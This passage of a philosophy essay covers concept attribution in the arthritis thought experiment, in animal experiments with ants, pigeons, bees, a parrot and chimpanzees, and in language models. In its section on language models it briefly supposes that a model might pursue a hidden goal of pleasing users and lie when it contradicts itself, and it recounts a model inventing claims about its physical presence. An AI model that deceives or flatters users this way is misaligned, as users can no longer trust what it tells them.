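But Davidson's treatment of Twin Earth offers Burge a reply. Davidson agreed that two physically identical beings can differ in what they think. He imagined lightning destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree into an exact replica of him. He thought the replica would at first mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them. He denied that such differences threaten self-knowledge. If we ask Oscar and his double what they believe about the liquid in their glasses, both answer correctly in the same words, because we have to interpret each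 answer differently. Likewise, each of the two patients can say "I believe I have arthritis in my thigh" and be right about what he believes. The first patient can't correctly explain what arthritis is, but he may not need to in order to know which belief he has.

### What explains the visit to the doctor

Bilgrami shares Davidson's concern about self-knowledge and denies that communal usage settles the sense of an individual's words. Andrés Balsera applies his main argument to the patient. If ARTHRITIS is the concept of a disease that affects only joints, then crediting the patient with it means also crediting him with the belief that his thigh has a disease that only joints can have. That belief is contradictory, yet he seems perfectly rational. We could say that he doesn't know what his own concept involves, but then he doesn't know what he thinks. We could instead split content into two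 kinds, only one of which he knows, but Burge and Bilgrami both reject that.

Burge tries to avoid the contradiction by distinguishing a concept from the explanation a person could give of it on reflection. The patient can then have the concept ARTHRITIS but explain it wrongly. Bilgrami suspects that this reintroduces two kinds of content under another name. Andrés Balsera disagrees, because Burge doesn't make the concept and the explanation fully independent. On Burge's view, someone who could give no reasonable account of how he used a word wouldn't have the concept.

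Bilgrami would describe the ailment in terms that the patient would recognise. Roughly, the patient believes that the painful condition he has had in his hands for years has now reached his thigh. This belief and his wish for treatment explain why he goes to the doctor. They also explain why the man in the other community goes, so the difference that Burge finds between their beliefs does not seem to help explain their visits.

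The patient's behaviour after the doctor corrects him may be evidence of which concept he had. If "arthritis" were only his name for whatever hurts in his hands and thigh, he would learn from the doctor only that other people use the word differently. He could reply that he still has the thing he was worried about. Instead, he gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong. He seems to have been trying to talk about the disease that doctors call "arthritis".

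Bilgrami could treat that as part of the patient's own conception of arthritis as, among other things, whatever the experts call "arthritis". He thinks an externalist who says this has abandoned externalism, because a description in the patient's head now determines what the patient is thinking of. Andrés Balsera replies with Putnam's argument that each man's description refers to the experts in his own community, so the two descriptions pick out different experts and different ailments.

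Jackman argues similarly in *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism* that speakers implicitly understand their language as a shared practice about which they can be mistaken. Once we count this among the patient's beliefs, we need to tie his word to communal usage to make his beliefs consistent. This seems the most promising compromise. Communal usage matters because of what the patient himself believes, and it would matter much less for someone who ignored the doctor.

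Andrés Balsera also thinks locality has an odd consequence. When the patient compares symptoms with a neighbour who has arthritis, both have the few basic beliefs that are relevant, so they share a concept. When the patient talks to his doctor, more sophisticated beliefs become relevant, and the two seem not to share one. But Bilgrami needn't accept that a doctor's specialist knowledge is relevant to everything that happens in a consultation. We need it to explain why the doctor chooses one drug over another, but not to explain why the patient asks for help.

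### Mastering a standard or being answerable to it

These arguments stem from a disagreement about what having a concept involves. In *Thoughts Without Masters*, Greenberg (2010) describes most leading theories as versions of the *achievement view*. On this view, having a thought that involves a concept means being disposed to meet a condition associated with the concept, such as making certain inferences or sorting things correctly. Greenberg argues that this view requires a thinker to fully grasp a concept to have any thoughts involving it, though most theorists would make an exception for people who defer to others.

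Greenberg prefers the *responsibility view*, on which a thinker who has a concept must be subject to the standard associated with it but needn't be able to meet it. Similarly, a chess player who thinks she may castle out of check still breaks the rules when she does it. The patient is likewise subject to a standard that limits arthritis to the joints, so he makes a mistake when he applies the word to his thigh.

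Davidson objected to this sort of view. He accepted that we hold people responsible for knowing what their words mean, and may treat them as committed to positions they never knew they had taken, but he thought this had nothing directly to do with what they meant or believed. Someone who signs a contract without reading it is bound by its clause about late fees, but signing doesn't give them any beliefs about late fees. The patient's case differs in one respect: he treats the doctor's standard as the one he was trying to meet all along, which makes it more reasonable to use that standard in describing his belief.

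But deference isn't always available. Greenberg claims that people can have thoughts involving concepts that *nobody* fully grasps. A possible example is the concept of a limit, which people used in calculus long before anyone could define it satisfactorily. A defender of the achievement view could say that the early mathematicians had a cruder concept, but then it is hard to explain why the later definition seemed to capture what they had been looking for. Greenberg argues that reinterpretations of this kind don't provide a persuasive account.

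The responsibility view has to explain what makes a thinker answerable to one standard rather than another. Speaking the language can't be enough, because María speaks it and still lacks the concept UNFADING. So the view seems to require that the thinker also have something like Burge's minimum of competence, which is itself a modest achievement.

### Two ways to report the patient's belief

Some of the disagreement may come from an ambiguity in belief reports. Michel Seymour's *Two Concepts of Belief* distinguishes *material* reports, which give what a person in fact believes whether or not she knows it, from *intentional* reports, which give the belief as she conceives of it. The person would accept an intentional report if she understood the reporter's language. In one of Seymour's examples, a woman has heard that whales are mammals and would say so if asked. But whenever she sees a whale,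 she takes it for a big fish and says that this sort of animal isn't a mammal. Seymour suggests that, in the material sense, she believes that whales are not mammals, although she would deny it.

Suppose the doctor tells a colleague, "He believes he has arthritis in his thigh." This is plausibly true as a material report, since it relates the patient to the disease that his community's word picks out, but it is harder to judge as an intentional report. The patient would accept the sentence but reject "He believes that his thigh has a disease that only joints can have." Seymour's test works best for people who are competent with the words in the report, and the patient isn't fully competent with "arthritis". Seymour says that when someone hasn't mastered a sentence's meaning, it is as though only the sentence itself, and no paraphrase, could specify that meaning. That describes the patient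 well but doesn't settle which concept he has. Seymour intends the distinction between material and intentional reports to be neutral between Burge and his opponents.

In an earlier article, *Les expériences de Burge et les contenus de pensée* (1992), Seymour argued that Burge's cases concern attributions of attitudes, not the attitudes themselves. The philosopher Brian Loar had used this point against Burge. If the cases show only how people ordinarily report beliefs, cognitive psychology could still classify the beliefs themselves by what is inside the individual. Seymour considered this the most important objection to Burge and tried to answer it. If Loar is right, we can truly say that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh without knowing how he thinks of his illness.

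### Whether a correct attribution shows understanding

The table applies each view to the patient before the doctor corrects him. "Having" a concept means understanding it in the weakest sense, and "grasping" it means understanding it in the teacher's sense.

| View | Does he have ARTHRITIS? | Does he grasp the concept he has? | Does "attributed, therefore understood" hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | Yes | Partly | For having, but not for grasping |
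| Davidson | Not quite the doctor's concept | Largely, since his own beliefs help to fix it | Mostly, but for his own concept |
| Bilgrami | He has a local content in his own terms | As far as the visit requires | For as much of his conception as explains the visit |
| Achievement view, with no exception for deference | No | Yes, if he has a concept of his own | For both, because having a concept requires grasping it |
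| Responsibility view | Yes | Partly | For having, but not for grasping |
| Seymour, material report | The report doesn't settle this | The report doesn't settle this | No |
| Seymour, intentional report | Yes, if he counts as competent enough | Partly, if so | For having, if the report is true |

Inferring that someone understands a concept well because we can attribute it to them is safest on the achievement view, but only because that view requires more for the attribution. The view also changes how a doctor can correct the patient. Normally, the doctor would tell him that he had misunderstood what arthritis is. If he never had the concept, he couldn't have misunderstood it, and the doctor could tell him only that he had attached the word to a different concept.

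If Burge is right, how well someone grasps a concept also depends partly on other people. The first patient misapplies ARTHRITIS, while his double in the other community applies THARTHRITIS correctly, although their brains and behaviour are the same. By stipulation their experiences are the same too, including any feeling of understanding, so neither can tell from that feeling whether he understands his community's word.

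The patient's response to correction is therefore evidence of which concept he has. Saying "Then it must be something else" is evidence that he was trying to use the doctor's concept, whereas if he says "Then I need another word for what I've got", he probably had his own.

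## Testing animals for concepts

Animals can rarely give the kind of reply that the arthritis patient gave his doctor, so researchers usually begin by checking whether an animal sorts things as people would. Shea notes that by "concept" these researchers often mean only the ability to respond to a whole category, or to learn an abstract one such as same and different. But an animal may sort things correctly using a cue that has little to do with the concept.

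### Ants that carry out the dead

When a harvester ant finds the body of a nestmate that has been decomposing for a day or more, she carries it to the refuse pile. The biologist Edward O. Wilson reported that ants also carry off bits of paper treated with an extract of dead ants. They will remove almost anything daubed with oleic acid, which decaying corpses give off, even a living nestmate.

Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, used these ants to distinguish recognising something dead from recognising it *as* dead. Dead ants are normally the only things around an ant that smell of oleic acid, so an ant that responds only to the smell will reliably pick out dead nestmates, and in that sense it recognises them. But it will also carry off a live nestmate daubed with the acid, so we have no reason to think it recognises any nestmate *as* dead.

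People can also sort things without having the concept. Allen and Hauser imagine teaching someone to pick out distributors from other car engine parts by their shape. Someone who also knows what distributors do could recognise one with an unfamiliar shape, and might reject a part that only looked like one.

Allen and Hauser proposed two tests for a concept of this less perceptual kind. An animal that has the concept should be able to get information from various perceptual cues and use it in a range of situations. It should also be able to change what it treats as evidence. For example, people once took the lack of a pulse to mean that someone was dead, but since cardiopulmonary resuscitation was introduced, they have treated it only as a sign of death.

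Allen and Hauser described an imaginary experiment for each test. In one, a vervet monkey's infant has died, and researchers play a recording of its distress call from a hidden speaker. If the mother looks towards the speaker as she did when the infant was alive, we learn little. If she starts searching, she may think the infant is nearby. Allen and Hauser thought ignoring the call would be the most revealing response, because a mother who believed her infant was only missing would do better to search. They admitted that a lack of response is hard to interpret, since she might not have heard the call.

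In the other experiment, researchers would give an animal a drug that makes it look dead, and its companions would see it revive. The researchers would later repeat this with the same animal and then with a different one. If the companions stopped reacting to a drugged animal as if it were dead, but still reacted in the usual way when they had seen an animal killed, they would be distinguishing death from its usual signs. Allen and Hauser said that the experiment would be hard to justify ethically.

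Even a clear result would not show exactly which concept the animals had. Allen and Hauser accepted this and claimed only that such tests could show that animals have inner representations that work rather like our concepts. Monsó (2019), in *How to Tell If Animals Can Understand Death*, proposes that to have a concept of death, an animal must grasp that a dead individual no longer does the things living ones do, and that this is permanent. It needn't know that every animal dies or that it will die itself. An animal that expects the body to get up at any moment has something closer to a concept of sleep.

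Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, also hold that telling things apart isn't enough for having a concept. Like Allen and Hauser, they look for some independence from particular cues, so that different cues can lead to the same behaviour and one cue can lead to different behaviour. They add that a concept must belong to at least a small network of concepts. To have RED, for example, an animal should treat red and green as alternatives within one group, colours, and treat shapes as another group. In later work on belief with Tobias Starzak, Newen again put flexibility first. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists chimpanzees, scrub jays and crows among the animals that Newen and Starzak credit with beliefs.

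### Pigeons and photographs

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained five pigeons with more than 1,200 slides, about half of which showed people. The birds got food for pecking when a slide showed a person, and they learned to peck much more at those slides. In 1976 Herrnstein and two colleagues ran three similar experiments, with pictures of trees, water and one particular person.

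A simpler explanation is that the pigeons used a single visual cue, such as a patch of green for trees. To rule this out, Herrnstein and his colleagues included hard examples in their 1976 experiments, such as distant trees or parts of trees, and near misses, such as celery and a vine climbing a wall. The pigeons still sorted the pictures well. The researchers argued that no simple list of visual elements would cover all the tree pictures, which have only a family resemblance to one another.

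This makes a single cue unlikely, but Allen and Hauser point out that people could also sort distributors by a family resemblance between their shapes. The pigeons may have learned a complicated mixture of visual features without connecting the pictures to anything else about trees. We would have better evidence of the concept TREE if a pigeon learned something new about trees in one setting, such as that they now held food, and acted on it with other trees in a different setting. Michael D'Amato and Paul van Sant ran similar experiments on cebus monkeys, using slides of people. They claimed some evidence for a concept but conceded that they couldn't separate it from generalisation between similar pictures.

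### A rule that bees carry from smell to sight

Tests of sameness avoid part of this problem, because two things can match each other without looking like anything the animal trained on. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) describes an experiment that Giurfa and his colleagues published in 2001. Bees flew into a Y-shaped maze and saw a blue or a yellow disc at the entrance. Inside, one arm had a blue disc and the other a yellow one, and the bees found sugar water only in the arm whose disc matched the one at the entrance. The experimenters varied the colour at the entrance and the side with the reward, so a bee couldn't succeed by always choosing blue or always turning left.

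After 60 trials, the experimenters replaced the colours with black-and-white gratings, one vertical and one horizontal. The bees chose the grating that matched the one at the entrance, although they had never trained with gratings. Bees trained with either gratings or odours could match colours. Other bees learned to choose the option that differed from the sample. On average the bees were right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

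Critics suggested that the bees were showing flower constancy, the habit of returning to a kind of flower that has provided food. Giurfa answers that this habit depends on finding food at the flower, and the bees found none at the entrance. Flower constancy also can't explain how bees learned to choose the option that didn't match.

*Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) gives a better simple explanation. Certain cells in a bee's brain respond up to 50 per cent less when a stimulus is repeated, and the effect lasts several minutes. After a bee sees blue at the entrance, these cells respond less to blue inside the maze than to yellow. The bee could find the matching arm by learning to approach whatever produces the weaker response, and bees trained to choose the non-matching arm could learn to avoid it. This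 works for colours, gratings and smells because it depends only on the strength of the response. A computer model of the bee's brain that included this effect learned at about the same rate as real bees and transferred both rules to new stimuli.

So transfer to a new sense, which looks like the most impressive part of the experiment, may need only a detector of novelty. Giurfa thinks the model shows how a small brain can learn sameness, and in a way he is right, since novelty is a relation between what is present and what came before. It is harder to explain in this way an experiment in which bees matched arrays by the number of items in them. They succeeded with two and three items, even when the colours, shapes and arrangement changed, but became unreliable at four. Weaker responses to a repeated colour wouldn't help them match by number, although cells that respond to number might also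 respond more weakly when a number is repeated.

### Asking a parrot what is different

By the mid-1980s Alex, an African grey parrot, used English words for more than 80 objects. Pepperberg (1987), in *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, tested whether he could also say how two objects were alike or different. A trainer showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" He had to answer "color", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. For a green wooden triangle and a blue wooden triangle, the right answer to "What's different?" was "color", not "green" or "blue".

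Pepperberg trained the parrot Alex with only red, green and blue objects, in two shapes and two materials, so she could test him on many things he hadn't trained with. Some were entirely new to him, such as toy cars and a pink woollen pompom, and he had no words for some of their colours or materials.

Animals can pick up unintended signals from people who know the answer, so trainers who had never taught Alex this task asked the questions. The principal trainer sat with her back to him and repeated aloud what she heard him say. The trainers asked only one or two of these questions in a session, mixed with questions on other topics.

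Alex might also have ignored the question and named whichever feature stood out. Pepperberg checked for this with questions that had two right answers. If Alex saw a yellow and a blue wooden triangle and heard "What's same?", he could correctly say "shape" or "mah-mah" (his word for material). A bird that looked only for the feature that differed would say "color", the one wrong answer. The table gives his first answers in each kind of test.

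| Test | Correct first answers | Score | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects similar to those in training | 69 of 99 | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| At least one object very unlike those in training | 79 of 96 | 82.3% | 33.3% |
| Questions with two right answers | 49 of 55 | 89.1% | 66.7% |

Alex did better with unfamiliar objects, which seems odd. Pepperberg's explanation is that he was given the objects when he answered correctly, and a new thing to chew apart gave him a reason to pay attention. A novelty detector would explain Alex's results much less easily than the bees', because he had to give different answers about the same pair depending on the question. But his results come from a single bird with years of training, so they show what a grey parrot can learn and not what grey parrots normally do.

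Pepperberg left open whether Alex could compare one relation with another. In a relational matching task, an animal that sees two circles must choose two squares over a star and a cross. Neither option repeats anything in the sample, so the bees' method of comparing each option with the sample wouldn't work. *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, a thesis on animal concepts, takes the success of crows and amazon parrots at such tasks as evidence that they have concepts. A bird might still succeed by noticing how varied each pair looks, which is a good reason to test it with other materials and questions.

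### Chimpanzees that reconsider a clue

None of these experiments tests whether an animal can change what it treats as evidence, but *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, 2025) came closer. Chimpanzees chose between boxes, one of which contained food. They got a clue pointing to one box and chose, then got a clue pointing to another and could choose again. Some clues were strong, such as seeing the food, and others were weak, such as hearing something rattle.

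The researchers varied which clue came first to test whether the chimpanzees were simply following the latest one, which would have made them switch every time. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new clue was stronger and to keep their first choice when the new one was weaker.

The chimpanzees could still have been following a fixed rule of trusting sight over sound. In a further experiment, they discovered that an earlier clue had been misleading, for instance because a stone had made the rattling noise, and they took this into account. An ant never learns to discount oleic acid in this way. The result supports crediting chimpanzees with beliefs about where the food is that don't depend on any one kind of clue. It is weaker evidence of how they think of the food.

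### Thoughts that come apart and recombine

According to the generality constraint, an animal that can think of one thing as red and another as square should also be able to think of the first as square and the second as red. The pigeons had no opportunity to show this because they could only peck or not peck. Alex had more opportunity because he was asked what was the same and what was different across three categories (colour, shape and material), which gives six combinations, such as "same colour" or "different shape". With the least familiar objects, at least three quarters of his answers were right for each combination, counting repeated attempts. He seems to have been able to combine each category with both SAME and DIFFERENT. Still, six combinations are few compared with the range of thoughts a person can form about colour.

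The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued that we should expect such partial cases. In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), she holds that conceptual thinkers must be able to form many of the thoughts that result from recombining their representational abilities, and to do so even when the things they are thinking about are absent. An animal can meet either condition to varying degrees. Camp gives particular weight to thoughts that an animal brings up for its own purposes, for example when working out how to get something it can't see.

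Judging by Wilson's results, harvester ants do badly on both conditions. Honeybees can apply one rule to several kinds of stimulus, but they remember the sample for only about five seconds, and the options are in view when they choose. Alex answered questions about objects in front of him, but he also asked for things that were elsewhere, such as cork or a trip to his gym. About three quarters of the time he wanted what he had asked for, and when offered a substitute, he usually said "no" and repeated the request.

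Camp's account explains why neither a simple yes nor a simple no seems right for the bees. However, it gives no definite answer to whether a given animal has a given concept, whereas Burge treats having a concept as all or nothing. Monsó accepts that the concept of death can be had to different degrees, and points out that children take about ten years to master it, although we credit them with some understanding long before then.

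Beck (2011) argues in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* that some animal thinking violates the constraint. Many animals track quantities approximately, and can tell two quantities apart only if the ratio between them is large enough. Suppose a pigeon can distinguish two numbers of pecks only if the larger is at least a fifth greater than the smaller. It can then represent 20 as fewer than 25, since 25/20 = 1.25, and 24 as fewer than 30, since 30/24 = 1.25. By the generality constraint, it should also be able to represent 24 as fewer than 25, but it can't, because 25/24 is only about 1.04.

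A person who can't see which of two crowds is larger can still think that 24 is less than 25, because she can count. The pigeon's approximate sense of quantity gives it no other way to form the comparison, so the pigeon isn't just bad at applying a thought it has. Beck thinks the limit comes from how that sense represents quantities. We could compare its representations to bars that get blurrier as they get longer, so that bars of similar length can't stand for different numbers. He concludes that these representations aren't conceptual, even though animals reason with them. His argument concerns only this one system, so a pigeon could lack numerical concepts and still have others.

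### How the main views read these results

Interpretivists can deny that ants have the concept of death because an explanation in terms of oleic acid predicts more of their behaviour. If we credit an ant with the belief that her nestmate is dead, we will expect her to leave a struggling nestmate alone, but she doesn't. Attributing concepts works better for Alex, since explaining his answers without COLOUR or SHAPE would take a very long list of objects and questions. On Bilgrami's locality thesis, though, we can say only that Alex uses as much of a conception of colour as his answers require, which doesn't include knowing that colours fade or that paint can change them.

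Alex is an awkward case for philosophers who think that concepts require language, because it isn't clear whether he had language. Hudin, in *Did Alex Have Language?*, argues that Alex met Davidson's requirements for having a language and Searle's for performing speech acts. Unlike the parrot Brandom imagined, Alex could also group colours together and contrast them with shapes. Brandom could answer that Alex never gave or asked for reasons. Davidson would ask whether Alex ever thought that he had been wrong, and the fact that he tried again when told "No!" doesn't settle that. The chimpanzees come closer to showing this, since they reconsidered a choice when they learned that a clue was misleading. But Davidson could say that they, like Malcolm's dog at the oak, formed a new belief without thinking of the old one as false.

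The model of the bee's brain is the kind of evidence needed by those who think inner workings matter. If the model is correct, a single mechanism explains the bees' success with colours, gratings and smells, which roughly meets Evans's requirement that the same ability be used in different thoughts. Yet few people would say that a novelty detector has the concept of sameness just because it works the same way for every kind of stimulus. Evans's other requirement, that the ability combine with others, supports this doubt, because nobody has shown that a bee can use its sense of sameness for much besides choosing where to fly next.

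All three camps can agree that more varied behaviour strengthens an attribution. Interpretivists think it rules out rival interpretations, while representationalists think it makes a separate trick for each task less likely. Even Davidson accepted that the range of what animals do makes them more like us. The most useful next experiment is therefore usually one that uses a different kind of task. For example, an animal that has learned to match colours could be tested on whether it can use the same relation to find hidden food or to tell whether someone has swapped a familiar object for another.

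## Attributing concepts to language models

Interpreters have far more behaviour to go on with a language model than they ever had with an animal. Alex the parrot could answer only a few kinds of question, while a language model will discuss water, arthritis or death for as long as anyone likes. But the model learned to produce its words from what people had already written.

A language model is a program that predicts text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains how a model continues "The cat sat on the". The model splits the text into tokens, which are roughly words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It revises these lists over many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier words to the list for each word, so the list for "sat" may come to reflect that a cat did the sitting. The model uses the last list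 to compute a probability for every possible next word. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During training, developers adjust the model's internal settings, called weights, until it predicts existing text well. They then adjust the weights further so that it gives more answers that people or other models rate highly.

The first stage of a language model's training doesn't directly reward truth or understanding, yet models now produce original mathematics. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. It is hard to describe this achievement without crediting the model with the concept of distance, but the model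 might still lack that concept.

### A new name for Robespierre

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people know. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop a strict version of this view, which they call bibliotechnism, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* It holds that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that any meaning in their output comes from the people who wrote the training text. In the simplest comparison, the word "Shakespeare" in a photocopied biography refers to the poet because the biography's author used it that way, and it would still do so if the wind had blown the page into the copier.

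Unlike a photocopier, a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald think that bibliotechnists can explain most of these. For example, a program could take "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swap in another name to get "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it is still meaningful because its words keep their reference and the program preserves the structure that made the original intelligible. Language models seem to preserve intelligibility too, since they would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish.

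Names that a model invents are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for them and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, died in the Thermidorian Reaction and appears to be Robespierre. If no earlier writer had called Robespierre by that name, the model can't have copied what the name refers to from its training text. On a standard theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for a particular thing. If models have intentions, the same theory explains how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre.

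Somebody else's intentions don't easily explain how the name gets its reference. The maker of a thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones that nobody has thought about, and a model's developers might have a similarly general intention. But one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to conclude that only the chatbot's words would mean anything. The user's intentions don't seem necessary either, because a program that strings words together at random might produce the same request, and the answer would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well. A reader's interpretation doesn't seem to be enough, because people could learn about the weather from a frog whose croak sounds like "rain" and comes only before wet days, and we wouldn't say that the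 frog had used an English word.

These replies assume that the name refers to someone. A bibliotechnist can deny this while accepting that most of a model's output has meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with that position. They claim only that invented names are some evidence of beliefs and intentions.

An interpreter could look for more evidence by asking about Marion Starlight. Someone who had Robespierre in mind would say that Marion Starlight came from Arras and had been a lawyer. We can also rerun a model, though not a person, a hundred times from the first sentence of the description. If some continuations describe Robespierre and others describe his ally Saint-Just, the model probably hadn't settled on anyone when it introduced the name.

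Lederman and Mahowald also make a more general case on behalf of interpretivists. They propose that a system has beliefs if that hypothesis predicts its behaviour accurately, works in a wide range of situations and is easy to use. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history. It will then say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French, which we can predict by supposing that it believes what we told it. A full account of its weights would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to make such predictions. We can still attribute beliefs to the model even if it makes something up. If it adds, with no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its answers about Lu constantly contradicted each other, we would have to stop attributing the belief to it, as we did with Mrs T.

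### Which thing has the belief?

A belief attributed to a language model could belong to the trained network, one conversation or the character that the model plays. With a person, there is rarely any doubt about whose belief it is. The choice between these candidates matters to interpretivists because they need a pattern of behaviour that belongs to a single agent.

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models act in a stable enough way to have goals. They don't think it matters much that most models can act only by producing text, since a person who could act only by typing could still want things. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the responder. Coding agents, models with access to files and other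 software, provide better evidence. They divide a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when a step fails. It is natural to explain this behaviour by what the agents believe about the code and what they intend to do next.

Other facts about these agents make the attributions less secure. Their goals come from a user's instructions, and according to Goldstein and Levinstein, they start each session with no memory of earlier ones. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to crediting models with beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent, so that one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in a poem requested in another conversation. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user,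 explains all the variation, and a model that contradicts itself is lying.

Attributing a hidden goal to a model requires independent evidence. Otherwise an interpreter could use such a goal to excuse any inconsistency, as with Smith's mental territories. If the goal is to please users, the model's answers should shift towards what each user seems to want, which researchers can test.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend specifying the system before asking what it understands. They distinguish a trained model, whose weights no longer change, from the same model with access to tools or instructions, and from a larger unit that includes, for example, the person guiding the model. The table adds the single conversation and the character to their list.

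| Candidate | What holds it together | Evidence of coherence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Its weights | The same knowledge is available in every conversation | Small changes of wording alter what it does |
| One conversation | The text so far | Later answers use earlier information | It may end after a few lines |
| Character | A name, a manner and a set of claims about itself | Users can predict what a helpful assistant will say | Some of its claims have no connection with anything it can do |
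| Network with tools | Files, plans and test results | It can finish long tasks | Its goals come from the user |
| Network and user together | The exchange between them | They can solve problems that the network alone can't | The user may be doing the understanding |

The character is the least secure of these. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes how the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a vending machine in its offices. Claudius claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. We can follow this as we would a story, but attributing a belief about a blazer to Claudius doesn't explain anything the system could go on to do.

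Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested treating all such talk as role-play, so that we can use words like "believes" without concluding that the model literally has beliefs. Shevlin points out that role-play normally involves an actor. We can predict what a character on stage will do because a real person intends to portray someone angry or afraid. If nothing behind the chatbot has mental states, we need another explanation for why our predictions succeed. The model may be stitching together fragments of human writing, as in the Surrealist game where each player adds to a drawing after seeing only part of it. Shevlin thinks this explanation fits early models, which drifted between voices, better than recent assistants, which developers have trained to keep one personality.

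We can choose different candidates for different attributions. The belief that Lu is a professor belongs to one conversation, because the model acquired it there and won't have it in the next. But whatever enables the model to use the concept PROFESSOR is in the weights, which all conversations share. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly distinguish lasting representations in the weights from temporary ones that occur while the model processes a prompt. So we could credit the network with concepts and each conversation with thoughts that use them, much as Bilgrami's local contents draw on everything a person associates with a word. Opinions that change between conversations are evidence against a lasting believer, but not necessarily against a lasting concept.

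### Right definitions and wrong examples

A model that defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it gives us more reason to doubt that it has the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, GPT-4o explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but then completed one with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

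In one study, researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked them to sort examples from non-examples, and to produce and edit examples. After giving a correct definition, the models still failed about 40 per cent of the time when producing or editing examples. For sorting, the average failure score was 0.55, on a scale where perfect sorting scores 0 and guessing scores 1. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so we can't infer from these figures how often the models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

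The study's design matters more than the rates. A teacher can test a few uses of a concept because people who define it well can usually apply it, and people's misunderstandings follow familiar patterns. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the same test is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Burge's patient mostly used "arthritis" correctly but would have explained it wrongly, whereas these models explained concepts correctly but misapplied them. A test that relied on definitions would have missed the problem.

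In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) warn against inferring from failures like these that a model lacks an ability. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in a few chunks and have no direct access to its letters, which is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Models also know the old riddle in which a surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" and turns out to be the boy's mother. Some gave the same answer even when told that the mother had died in the crash. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should have been Noah.

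The explanation that the models understood the concepts but something interfered fits isolated mistakes better than the pattern in the Potemkin study. People who miss the error about Moses don't make comparable errors with a large share of the other things they can define. A defender of this explanation would have to identify what interfered with so many different tasks. The models' definitions still show that they can connect a word with the words that define it, so we can still attribute that weaker ability to them.

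### Performance and what produces it

People can accept all these results and still disagree about whether a model understands a concept. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measurements. EQUATION calculates the distance from

*d* = ½*gt*²

where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. EQUATION ignores air resistance, so it can be less accurate at the times LOOK-UP has stored. In the example, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of a test right and EQUATION only 76 per cent. But suppose someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION answers ½ × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, whereas LOOK-UP has no answer unless that time is on its list.

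Supporters of what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account think understanding depends on what is inside a system, such as a representation of how distance depends on time. Supporters of an ability-based account think it consists in what the system can do. Both groups can prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP, but for different reasons. The first group sees LOOK-UP's failure at 2.5 seconds as a sign that it doesn't represent the law, while the second sees such failures as part of not understanding falling objects.

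This is close to the distinction between the evidential and constitutive readings of behaviour, and it affects how to interpret the Potemkin study. On an ability-based account, a language model that can't produce examples of a concept thereby understands it less well, while on a model-based account the failure is only evidence of weaker understanding, which evidence from inside the language model could outweigh.

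### What researchers find inside

Beckmann and Queloz argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that research on the inner workings of models supports a model-based claim. Researchers have found *features*, which are directions in the space of a model's internal activity that correspond to particular things or properties. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, becomes active for the Golden Gate Bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages and pictures of it. Its strongest responses are all to that bridge. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

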